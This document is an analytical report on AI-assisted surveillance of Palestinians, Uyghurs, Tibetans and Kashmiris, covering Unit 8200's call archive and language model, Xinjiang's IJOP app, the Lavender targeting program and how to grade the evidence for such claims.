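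The simplest way for analysts to find the few conversations worth reading is a keyword search. A Unit 8200 system called "noisy message" goes further by scanning all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and giving each one a risk rating based on whether it contains suspicious words. The Guardian's sources said it can pick out people who mention weapons or talk about wanting to die. Idioms can cause false alarms. *Tu'burni*, an endearment in Levantine Arabic, literally means "may you bury me". The unit's linguists surely know that one, but slang changes quickly, and people who expect the army to be listening choose harmless words.

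False alarms are also a bigger problem than with Hebron's cameras, because there are far more messages than passers-by. Suppose people send five million messages in a day and 50 of them reflect a real plan to attack someone. If the software finds 45 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, it will produce about 5,000 false alarms, more than a hundred for each correct one.

Finally, a large language model can summarise the results or answer an officer's question. Typically, the software searches the archive for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which generates an answer from them. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs, told +972 Magazine that an officer could use such a chatbot to find out whether two people had ever met, even if the evidence was scattered across several databases, but he acknowledged that the answers often make no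 sense. An answer can include a meeting that never happened, or treat two men with the same name as one person. If the search misses the relevant call, the answer may be "no" when it should be "unknown".

These errors add up. If transcription, translation, search and summary each got a particular fact right 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the final report would have it right about 81% of the time. An analyst who understands Arabic can catch many mistakes by playing the recording. But if the unit deletes the audio after a month and keeps only the transcript or summary, nobody can check the text against what the person said.

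### The call archive on Microsoft's servers

In 2015 Israelis faced a wave of stabbings and car attacks, many of them by Palestinian teenagers whom the security services had never heard of. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the command responsible for the West Bank, concluded that watching known suspects was not enough. An officer who served under him described his approach as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel took over Unit 8200 in early 2021, and that November he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle to discuss moving the unit's data to Azure, the company's cloud computing platform. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then set up a separate area of Azure with extra security, and the system began operating in 2022.

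Leaked Microsoft documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data on the company's servers in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The location worried some Israeli officials. +972 Magazine reported that the Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The ministry noted that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law, but the unit went ahead anyway.

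The journalists equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio. This is correct for recordings at 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for music files. At that rate, an hour of audio takes up 57.6 megabytes, so 11,500 terabytes can hold just under 200 million hours. Mobile networks often compress speech to about a tenth of that rate, so the same space could hold around two billion hours of such calls.

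It is unclear how much of the data consists of calls, or even how much belongs to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. The unit's slogan, "a million calls an hour", allows a rough check. At that rate, it would collect 720 million calls in a month. If the average call lasted two minutes, that would be 24 million hours of audio, which would take up about 1,400 terabytes at the journalists' conversion rate, or an eighth of the total in the Netherlands. The rest could be older calls, other kinds of intelligence or other units' files. The slogan may also describe an ambition or a busy hour. If the unit averaged a million calls an hour all day, it would collect nearly five calls a day for each of the roughly five million people in the West Bank and Gaza.

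Even so, no army could listen to 24 million hours of calls each month, which would take 150,000 people working full time. Officers therefore need transcription and search software to use the archive for anything beyond looking up people they already have in mind.

Three Unit 8200 sources told the journalists that the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes in Gaza and had shaped military operations in the West Bank, where the system was first used. One of them said that when officers planned to strike someone in a crowded area, they examined the calls of people nearby. The source's account leaves open whether they did this to avoid killing civilians, to confirm that the target was there, or both. In the West Bank, some in the unit claimed that material from the archive had been used to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them afterwards. One source said that when the army wants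 to arrest someone without a good enough reason, "that's where they find the excuse".

Several sources also insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Neither article describes a specific prevented attack that outsiders could verify, and the archive did not prevent Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Sariel resigned in 2024, accepting responsibility for the unit's part in that failure.

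The army first replied that its agreements with companies are legally supervised and that it follows international law in countering terrorism. After publication, it flatly denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or ever had. This denial is hard to reconcile with the leaked documents, and harder still with Microsoft's decision to end the unit's access to some of its technology, which the Guardian reported the next month in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

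The two August articles share their sources, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Microsoft's own records support the reported amount and location of the data, and the reported plan to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure. The claims about blackmail and airstrikes rest on accounts from anonymous officers, some of whom seem to have been repeating what colleagues told them. Still, the blackmail claims fit what former Unit 8200 soldiers testified publicly more than a decade ago. They said they had monitored civilians with no link to armed groups to learn about their debts, illnesses or sexual orientation, which the army could use as leverage.

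### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

In March 2025, five months before the story about the archive, the three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was building its own large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and Sayedoff, who presented himself as its leader, had already described it at a conference in Tel Aviv. The model's existence is therefore fairly certain.

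According to one source, the unit trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, which it obtained partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the investigation, added that the material included Lebanese dialects. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so 100 billion words would be about 11 million hours of talk if all of it came from speech. Sayedoff said that the army had tried to collect all the Arabic data that Israel had ever held.

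Before it set out to build its own model from intercepted calls, the unit tried to use an existing one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the army set up a team to find uses for the technology. The unit asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, so that it could run it on an internal system with no connection to the internet, but OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled spoken dialects poorly. The work progressed after October 2023, when the army called up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. An export licensing office would have little chance of noticing that kind of transfer, because the knowledge arrived with Israeli citizens reporting for duty.

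An army that needs training data also has a new reason to keep calls that have no intelligence value. One security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they are waiting outside the school. An analyst would ignore that call, but the source said "it's gold" for training a model on spoken Arabic. Zach Campbell, a technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected that the army was taking personal information from people suspected of no crime to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion.

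Sources expected the model to search large amounts of surveillance material quickly to answer questions about particular people. One source who followed the project said such tools could be used well beyond preventing shootings, for example to track human rights activists or monitor Palestinian construction in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and in March 2025 the journalists could not establish whether the army had begun to use it. The army declined to answer specific questions but said professionals follow a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

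Two sources told +972 Magazine that the smaller models already in use help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking", and said that the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during raids. Predicting what people will do goes much further than translating what they said. In Gaza, the army went further still with Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants.

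Intelligence sources said that in the West Bank, the number of arrests these tools make possible is a more pressing problem than their accuracy. The lists of suspects keep growing, and one source said that sometimes a division commander simply wants 100 arrests a month. The army can also hold people in administrative detention, without charge or trial, for renewable six-month periods on evidence they may not see. These detainees may never learn that a phone call was the reason, so they may be unable to ask for the recording and argue that the software misheard *biddish*, as an ordinary defendant could.

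### Uyghur and Tibetan in China

Chinese developers have also had trouble finding enough material in the languages the state wants to monitor. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for Uyghurs and Tibetans, who number about 12 million and 6 million in a population of 1.4 billion, according to *The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese models handled both languages poorly when the institute did its research. China's automated censorship relies on Chinese-language models, so it can miss posts in Uyghur or Tibetan.

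The state has therefore paid for the work itself. In 2019 and 2020, a government translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan. A Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory released a Uyghur translation app in 2021. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto servers that use Huawei's Ascend chips. That suggests a model already existed and that its owner expected to run it on Chinese hardware. Two months later China announced the launch of a Tibetan language model that still needed to be registered with regulators, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025).

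Monitoring systems need the same core technology as these products, which are not necessarily surveillance tools. Schools can use a Uyghur translation app, and Tibetan speakers may want a chatbot that understands them. Some of the laboratories, however, say openly that they want to build a monitoring system. In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing to develop language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. According to the laboratory's website, its research involves collecting social media posts in those languages and analysing text, pictures, emoticons and videos for sentiment and "sensitive" content. The goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect topics, follow trends, give early warnings and support decisions.

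That is good evidence of intent, since the laboratory has no obvious reason to invent it, but weak evidence of use. ASPI found no police force running the platform, and acknowledged that its evidence is "necessarily partial" because China is so closed to outside researchers. The closest link to actual policing is Kevin Zhang, director of a language laboratory at the Beijing Institute of Technology. According to ASPI's study, Zhang developed public-opinion analysis and minority-language software that supported the crackdown in Xinjiang, and now works on similar systems for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme.

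Many Uyghurs and Tibetans live in those countries, and the Minzu laboratory says its monitoring research covers the countries as well as China's minority regions. In March 2026, an interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* said that China was already expanding its minority-language monitoring software across the Belt and Road countries. The published evidence shows only that researchers want to build such systems and have funding to do so.

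### What users asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI has a different kind of evidence, because it can read what people type into ChatGPT. It has published four relevant accounts of users it banned. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) and *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) mention Uyghurs. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) concern online monitoring more generally. None describes a tool aimed specifically at Tibetans.

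| Published | What users wanted from ChatGPT | What OpenAI could establish |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sales descriptions and code repairs for a tool that monitors foreign social media; translations of notices about Uyghur rights protests | The code existed and named Meta's Llama model; whether anyone ran it is unknown |
| October 2025 | A proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" | The user wanted only the proposal; no evidence that anyone built the tool |
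| February 2026 | Edits to status reports on police operations against critics, which mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling and translation | Some of the operations matched real online activity; the claims about AI remain unconfirmed |
| June 2026 | A concept for a system that collects "harmful" posts by "key persons" and sends alerts | ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data, and none on collecting it |

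The tool in the February 2025 case was the closest to a finished product. Its makers called it the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant and said it looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They used ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. These were sales pitches, and companies that sell surveillance software often exaggerate. But they were also repairing code, which suggests that the product existed in some form.

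The proposed Uyghur warning model would have compared transport bookings with police records and alerted the authorities when "high-risk" people were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk". The tool would not have needed to understand Uyghur or use much AI, because matching names or identity numbers in two databases is an old and simple technique. Getting access to both sets of records is harder, and OpenAI concluded that the user was probably connected to a government entity.

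OpenAI sees only a small part of this activity. It does not offer ChatGPT in China, so these users had to bypass the restriction, often with a virtual private network, and officials who use Chinese models never appear in its data. The company described its October findings as "a limited snapshot" that was consistent with individual use, not adoption by whole institutions. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. The same publication promotes its idea of "democratic AI" and cites its submission to the US government on AI policy.

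The February 2026 case shows that a refusal may achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described teams in one province experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it controlled the servers, but developers do not control downloaded copies of their models.

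## Combining records to flag individuals

Data fusion means joining records from different sources into one file per person. A checkpoint scan shows when someone passed a certain gate, and a phone record shows whom they called, but neither alone is much help to police who want to pick a few suspects out of millions of people. Once the records are joined, officials can search for combinations, such as everyone in a village who has a relative abroad and recently switched off their phone. Software can then flag people from these files, using either fixed rules that officials have written or scores from a program trained on examples.

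Police in Xinjiang have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the best-documented rule-based system, to choose people for questioning and detention. The best-known machine-learned score comes from Lavender, the Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

### One file per person

Records are easiest to join when they share an identifier. In Xinjiang, phone companies, banks, hostels, long-distance bus companies and parcel firms must register their customers' real identities, and every citizen has a national identity number.

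Since July 2016, the region's petrol stations have read each car's number plate and required the driver to swipe an identity card. Software compares the number on the card with the owner's identity number in the vehicle register, which any database program can do. If the two numbers differ, the driver is using another person's car.

Other records contain no identity number, so the software has to infer whom they belong to. Street camera footage needs a correct face match before it can be added to the right person's file. Gates at some Xinjiang checkpoints, which the manufacturer calls "data doors", collect the unique identifiers of phones carried by people who think they are only showing a card. To file that record correctly, police need to know who was carrying the phone. As with intercepted calls, that may not be the subscriber. An officer may read in a woman's file that she called a number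 in Turkey when her son had the phone that day.

Flagging people for their family ties can greatly increase the number flagged. If police flag 1% of residents, and each has ten unflagged relatives with no overlap, a rule that also flags relatives raises the total to 11%.

Governments often buy these systems faster than they can connect them. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 Chinese procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, found that coordination between the systems was "partial at best".

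### Why fixed rules flag lawful conduct

Police want to find people who are planning violence, but databases don't record plans, so whoever writes a rule has to choose recorded behavior that a plotter might show. A bomb-maker may use a lot of electricity, but so may a welder or a family with a new heater. As with watch-list cameras, people planning violence are so rare that almost everyone the rule flags will be harmless.

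Adding rules increases the number of harmless people who are flagged. If each rule flags 2% of law-abiding residents in a year, independently of the other rules, then ten rules will flag about 18% of them at least once, and thirty rules will flag about 45%. How much this matters depends on what officials do next. They could treat a flag as a weak hint and drop most cases after a quick look, or they could make residents prove their innocence.

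### The police app in Xinjiang

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP. In March 2016 CETC announced a contract for a program that would collate information about people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Police and other officials use a phone app to exchange information with the central system. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* in 2019.

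The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the police servers. They generated the app's screens from its code and read the source code for pages they could not recreate. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The screens and code are strong evidence of the app's instructions to officials in the version of 20 November 2017, but weak evidence of how the central computers chose people. Code in the app was also not necessarily in use. It included a face recognition log-in from the Chinese company Face++, but Human Rights Watch established that this code did not work, and the company denied any relationship with the IJOP.

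Officials used the app to record personal details, from blood type to the colour of a car, and to report anyone they found suspicious. The app also sent them what the police call investigative missions. The central system alerted an official about a person, and the official questioned that person or their relatives, then recorded on a form whether the police should investigate further. Several forms contained menus of possible explanations.

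| Record | What caused an alert | Explanations on the app's menu |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | "Unusual" consumption | New appliances, renovation, the person is a farmer |
| Identity card | The system lost track of it | Work elsewhere, school, a tour, hospital |
| Vehicle | The system lost track of it | Under repair, unused, lent, sold |
| Vehicle | Second-hand, or its owner on a watch list | Borrowed from friends or family, used for business, transfer of ownership unfinished |

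The people who wrote the menus had evidently thought of the harmless explanations, but they still wrote rules that sent an official to the resident's door to decide whether the resident's answer was good enough.

The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, although using them was not a crime in China. It prompted officials to investigate people whose relatives had taken out a new phone number or stayed abroad for too long. A minority of its instructions concerned violence, such as checking phones for violent videos and watching the families of suicide bombers. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP consisted of simple conditional statements and that it was probably less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised. The organization could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods.

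The rules also restricted movement. At some checkpoints the system prompted officers to collect information from a flagged person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after several weeks in police detention, until an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day. In the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off an alarm at another mall's checkpoint when she scanned her card and looked into the camera. According to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), she had gone outside her police precinct.

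### The Aksu list

The app showed what could cause an alert, but not what happened to the people it flagged. A spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people in Aksu, a largely Uyghur prefecture, provided part of the answer. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, which passed it to Human Rights Watch (2020). Each row gave a person's name, the date they were detained in a "political education" camp, and usually a sentence explaining why.

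The researchers checked the list in several ways. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 names as close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to accounts on the messaging app WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on a public court blacklist, about the same proportion as in the Karakax list. That list is a similar file from another part of Xinjiang, which media outlets had published in February 2020. None of these checks is conclusive alone, but it would have been hard to forge a list that passed all of them.

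A woman the report calls Ms. T was detained for "links to sensitive countries". The spreadsheet listed four calls from a foreign number in March 2017 and the length of each in seconds. When the researchers rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered.

Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detentions, and accused none of those people of committing or planning violence. About one in five of this group, or about 2% of everyone on the list, had allegedly downloaded or shared extremist material. About four in five were related to someone who had done so or whom the police had detained. Others on the list had studied the Quran without permission, travelled to Kashgar or switched off their phones too often. One man's record went back to Quran lessons in the mid-1980s.

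The list includes only people whom officials sent to camps, so it can't show how many alerts they dismissed. The recorded reasons may also be justifications that officials found afterwards. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that at first officials arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or taken part in riots. Then the authorities set quotas for arrests, and officials began to detain drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, tired of the constant checks, they asked leading questions and filled in the forms to clear the alerts.

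This is one anonymous account, but former detainees independently told the UN human rights office that they had heard about quotas. If the account is right, better rules would not have kept many people out of the camps while the quotas were in place. The software supplied many names, each with a reason attached.

Officials also used IJOP data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, according to government documents from 2018 and 2019. In Turpan, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a programme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. In January 2020, CETC won a contract worth about 43 million US dollars for a system also called IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims.

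### China's explanation and the UN assessment

The Chinese government says it is fighting what it calls the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered serious violence, including the bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, in 2014. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that people were free to leave, and says they have closed. Officials also say there has been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since the end of 2016.

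A fall in attacks would be a real benefit, but it is hard to credit it to the IJOP. In the same years the authorities seized passports, built thousands of police posts and detained a large part of the population. Any of these measures could have reduced violence, while greatly harming people who had nothing to do with it. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the government controls nearly all information about attacks. Even the government's own count of 13,000 arrests is hard to reconcile with the scale of the programme. That is one in a thousand of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, while Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to one million people in the camps, or one in thirteen.

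The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its own assessment in August 2022, despite China's firm opposition. OHCHR (2022) interviewed former detainees and studied Chinese laws, official statements and leaked documents. It found a consistent pattern in which police software could automatically flag behaviour such as downloading religious material or contacting people abroad, and a flag could lead to detention. It concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention occurred from at least 2017 to 2019, but could not confirm how many people the authorities held.

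The assessment adds less about the software than its authority might suggest, because it relies partly on Human Rights Watch's analysis of the app and on files that journalists had already published. Its new evidence comes from interviews, in which detainees said that officials had sent them to camps for downloading WhatsApp, for having foreign connections or simply because their names were on a list. OHCHR also noted that police in Xinjiang had very broad powers and little independent oversight, and that the focus on Muslims was likely to be discriminatory. Residents who were wrongly flagged had no way to find out which rule had flagged them.

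### Phone searches and DNA collection in Tibet

Much of the policing that researchers associate with Xinjiang came from Tibet. After protests spread across the Tibetan plateau in 2008, the government stepped up surveillance there. Chen Quanguo, Tibet's Communist Party secretary until 2016, moved to Xinjiang that year and brought the "convenience police stations", small posts on street corners that together cover a whole town.

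Police particularly target Tibetans' phones. Human Rights Watch and Tibetan exile groups have reported many cases in which police searched phones and detained the owners over pictures of the Dalai Lama or contact with people abroad. Foreign journalists can't travel in Tibet without government permission, so most reports come through relatives and exile media, and individual cases are hard to verify. The pattern is still consistent with the rules in the Xinjiang app.

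The evidence on DNA is better because the police reported on their own progress. In 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used official posts and documents to estimate that police in the Tibet Autonomous Region had taken between about 920,000 and 1.2 million samples since June 2016, equal to between a quarter and a third of the population. The people sampled were not suspects, and Human Rights Watch found in the same year that police had taken blood from whole villages and from kindergarten children.

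DNA makes data fusion more powerful because relatives share it. Police who hold samples from a third of the population can often trace an unknown sample to a family, even if the person who left it never gave blood. They can also discover family ties missing from the household register, such as the parentage of an unregistered child, and residents can't change these ties as they can a phone number.

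Two groups that study Tibet, Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch, reported in 2024 that police there were merging records from several of their existing systems into one intelligence platform built on database software from the American company Oracle. That would make Tibet's system more like Xinjiang's. The groups worked largely from procurement documents, which describe what the police ordered but give little evidence of how well it works.

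### What records from 2025 and 2026 show

The leaked material on the IJOP is years old, so it can't show whether the platform still runs. The app dates from November 2017, the Aksu list from late 2018 and the Karakax list, which mentions the IJOP repeatedly, from around June 2019. There is much better evidence that the police have kept buying equipment that would supply such a system with data.

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses about 346,000 procurement records from government and company sources to trace surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), nearly 134,000 of the records, dated up to April 2025, come from Xinjiang, including the paramilitary corporation that runs part of it. Almost 42,000, dated up to June 2025, come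 from Tibet. These totals count the records C4ADS reviewed, so they don't measure how many cameras or databases the police bought.

Kondi found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring biometric systems that use AI. Most projects went through Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecommunications companies. The equipment makers included Hikvision and Uniview, which are under US sanctions. The 2017 app relied heavily on officials going house to house with forms, so buying more automated identification would be consistent with police wanting the same information with less labour, though the records alone can't confirm that motive.

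Some of the old categories have survived too. The app flagged people who had been abroad for too long, and the official terms that Tatlow and Feng quote from the C4ADS study include "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return" and "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons". The authorities evidently still sort people by type, even if they have replaced the software.

New laws can also expand what such a system looks for, without any new technology. Since July 2026 a national law on ethnic unity has forbidden parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" that unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce a law this broad. That is a prediction, and they have no police document showing that it has happened. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an official can add a category to a rule-based system in a few minutes.

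### Lavender's learned score

Some programs learn to score people from examples, without an official writing the rules. Developers give the program records of people they have labelled as militants, and it looks for features more common among those people than among everyone else. It then rates the rest of the population by how closely they resemble the examples.

This method avoids some of the crude mistakes of fixed rules, since a single odd electricity bill need not matter much. But the program has no definition of a militant except the examples, so it will reproduce any mistake in them. Suppose 1% of all residents often phone the ambulance service, and so do 1% of militants. The calls then don't help identify militants, and a well-designed program will ignore them. Now suppose the developers label some civil defence workers as militants, and these workers, who all phone the ambulance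 service often, make up a fifth of the examples. Almost 21% of the examples now make frequent calls, about 21 times the rate in the population. The program will treat those calls as a strong sign of militancy and give high scores to paramedics who were never in the examples.

In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described how the Lavender program was used in the first weeks of the Gaza war. It reportedly analysed material from mass surveillance, including phone data and social connections, and rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry. The program reportedly also flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people whose phone had once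 belonged to one.

Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred the likely method from a lecture that the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave in February 2023. The lecture described "positive unlabeled learning", in which a program learns from examples of people the army already suspects. Everyone else is unclassified, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch believes the lecture was about Lavender or a tool using the same technology, but could not examine the program itself.

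#### What a 10% error rate means in people

About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that the program was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence, the sources said. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

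If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were mistakes, 3,700 were not militants. If the officers checked a sample of 300 names, for example, chance alone could put the true error rate between roughly 7% and 13%, or 2,600 and 4,800 people. Two other uncertainties probably make the true number higher. The list was longest when the army lowered the score that made someone a target or defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and people with lower scores are more likely to be mistakes. If the officers checking the sample also counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, they would have missed some mistakes.

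The 3,700 mistakes equal about one for every 620 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a program can classify the vast majority of a population correctly and still put thousands of civilians on a list.

These were misidentifications, and the number doesn't include bystanders. Sources said the army preferred to bomb marked men at home, usually at night, and two said it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It is unknown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so multiplying these figures would not produce a credible death toll.

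An officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a male paramedic or a man carrying his brother's old phone. B. defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, since grieving soldiers make mistakes too, but it justifies using the score only alongside a real review.

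#### The army's denial

The IDF rejects the account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and officers must assess the expected harm to civilians before every strike.

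The army's denial that it uses software to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a Unit 8200 commander described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. The claim about the list is harder to judge, because both sides could be describing the same database. Formally, a name in Lavender may have been only a lead that an analyst had to confirm, but the officers allege that this check had shrunk to 20 seconds for junior militants.

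*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. The six officers are anonymous and spoke to the same publication. But they described their own work in detail, and B. approved of much of it, so the account does not come only from people who wanted to discredit the program. The army could test the central allegation with records it presumably holds, such as the time each analyst took to approve a target.

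## How good the evidence is, including Crimea, Kashmir and Western Sahara

News reports about surveillance in contested regions often treat a brochure, a purchase and an arrest as the same kind of proof. A licensing office has to separate them, because what a police force did with its last system is the best guide to what it will do with the next. Five grades of evidence help:

- Advertised: a company or government has announced the product.
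- Bought: an agency has signed a contract for it, or built it itself.
- Installed: the equipment or software is in place at a known site.
- In daily use: officials rely on it in their routine work.
- Shown to affect people: researchers can identify someone whom the system led officials to stop, detain or spy on, even if they withhold the name.

Each grade applies to a single claim, because a town can have cameras in daily use and face recognition that nobody has seen working. Evidence can also meet one grade without meeting the one before it. Researchers have found spyware on a phone without learning who bought it, and a sale can be certain even when nobody knows where the equipment went.

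### What each kind of source can prove

Tenders are good evidence of what an agency wanted and when. In 2021 police in Indian-administered Kashmir sought a supplier for 200 cameras with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police seek provider for live facial recognition surveillance*. A tender can't show that anyone delivered the cameras or that officers looked at the results. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, counted about 170 face recognition systems across India in 2024. According to The Wire (2025), an Indian news site, only 20 were reportedly operational, in Delhi, Maharashtra and Telangana. Tenders also don't cover whatever an agency buys without a public call.

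Leaked files show what officials wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. Forgery is the obvious risk, so Human Rights Watch called phone numbers from the Aksu list of detainees to check it. Even genuine files go out of date, and the person who leaked them chose what to leak.

Soldiers know how their unit used a tool in practice, including habits that no manual would mention, such as the contest in Hebron to photograph the most faces. They seldom know what happens on the server, and they repeat colleagues' stories. Residents are the best source on what happened to them, but a poor source on why it happened. If police arrest a man an hour after he walks past a camera, the software may have recognised him, or a neighbour may have called the police. The most useful witnesses describe what they saw on the table or the screen.

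Taking software apart, as Cure53 did with the Xinjiang police app, shows what the software can do and the instructions it gives users. This method can mislead because developers leave unused code in products, as they had with the app's face recognition log-in, and because the decisions may happen on a server that outsiders can't access.

Company records can show a customer, a date and a quantity, but they often don't show where the goods went after the first sale. Company denials need close reading for the same reason. In 2022 Reuters reported, in an article Prothom Alo published as *Myanmar extends Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities*, that Myanmar's military government was installing cameras from Hikvision and two other Chinese makers. Hikvision replied that it had never sold directly to government authorities in Myanmar and had sold no face recognition technology into the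 country. The report and the denial could both be true, since local contractors had bought the cameras. Reuters's sources said these contractors sometimes added face recognition software from local or regional companies because Chinese licences cost too much.

A claim repeated in several reports may rest on a single source. *AI Accountability in the Context of Genocide and Occupation*, from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes face recognition in the West Bank and Unit 8200's call archive, citing Amnesty International for both. It is a useful source on the campaigns against these systems, but it does not independently confirm that they exist.

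### Kashmir

Police in Kashmir publicise their use of face recognition. In June 2025, two months after the attack near Pahalgam, they announced that they had detained a carpenter after the software flagged him at a checkpoint in the area. The checkpoint is on the way to a base camp for the Amarnath pilgrimage, an annual Hindu journey to a cave shrine. Sources told The Wire that police had loaded the system with records of suspected "overground workers", the police term for people accused of helping militants without fighting.

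In July 2026 police announced four more detentions on the same route. Wani (2026) reported the first three in *Kashmir Police use facial recognition to arrest three alleged OGWs of militants*. Three days later police named a fourth man and his home town, according to Prokerala's *J&K Police detains overground worker at Nunwan in Anantnag* (2026). These cases reach the highest grade, but the police are the only source for them.

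The press has been unreliable about dates. The Wire described the 2025 detention as the first official confirmation that police used the technology, and Wani described the 2026 arrests as the first of their kind. But police in Kulgam district had announced in May 2024 that they had installed face recognition at a tunnel on the Srinagar-Jammu highway, according to Udayavani's *J&K* (2024).

Police said that officers checked each man after the alert and confirmed that he was an overground worker. The software had therefore probably matched him to the right person on the list, but that does not show whether he had done anything wrong. The Wire reported that the police list holds hundreds of people named in militancy cases, and that courts have granted most of them bail. Its sources said nobody with a police record could travel the road beyond the town of Mattan until the pilgrimage ended. If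 they were right, the software was helping to enforce a travel ban on people whom courts had released on bail.

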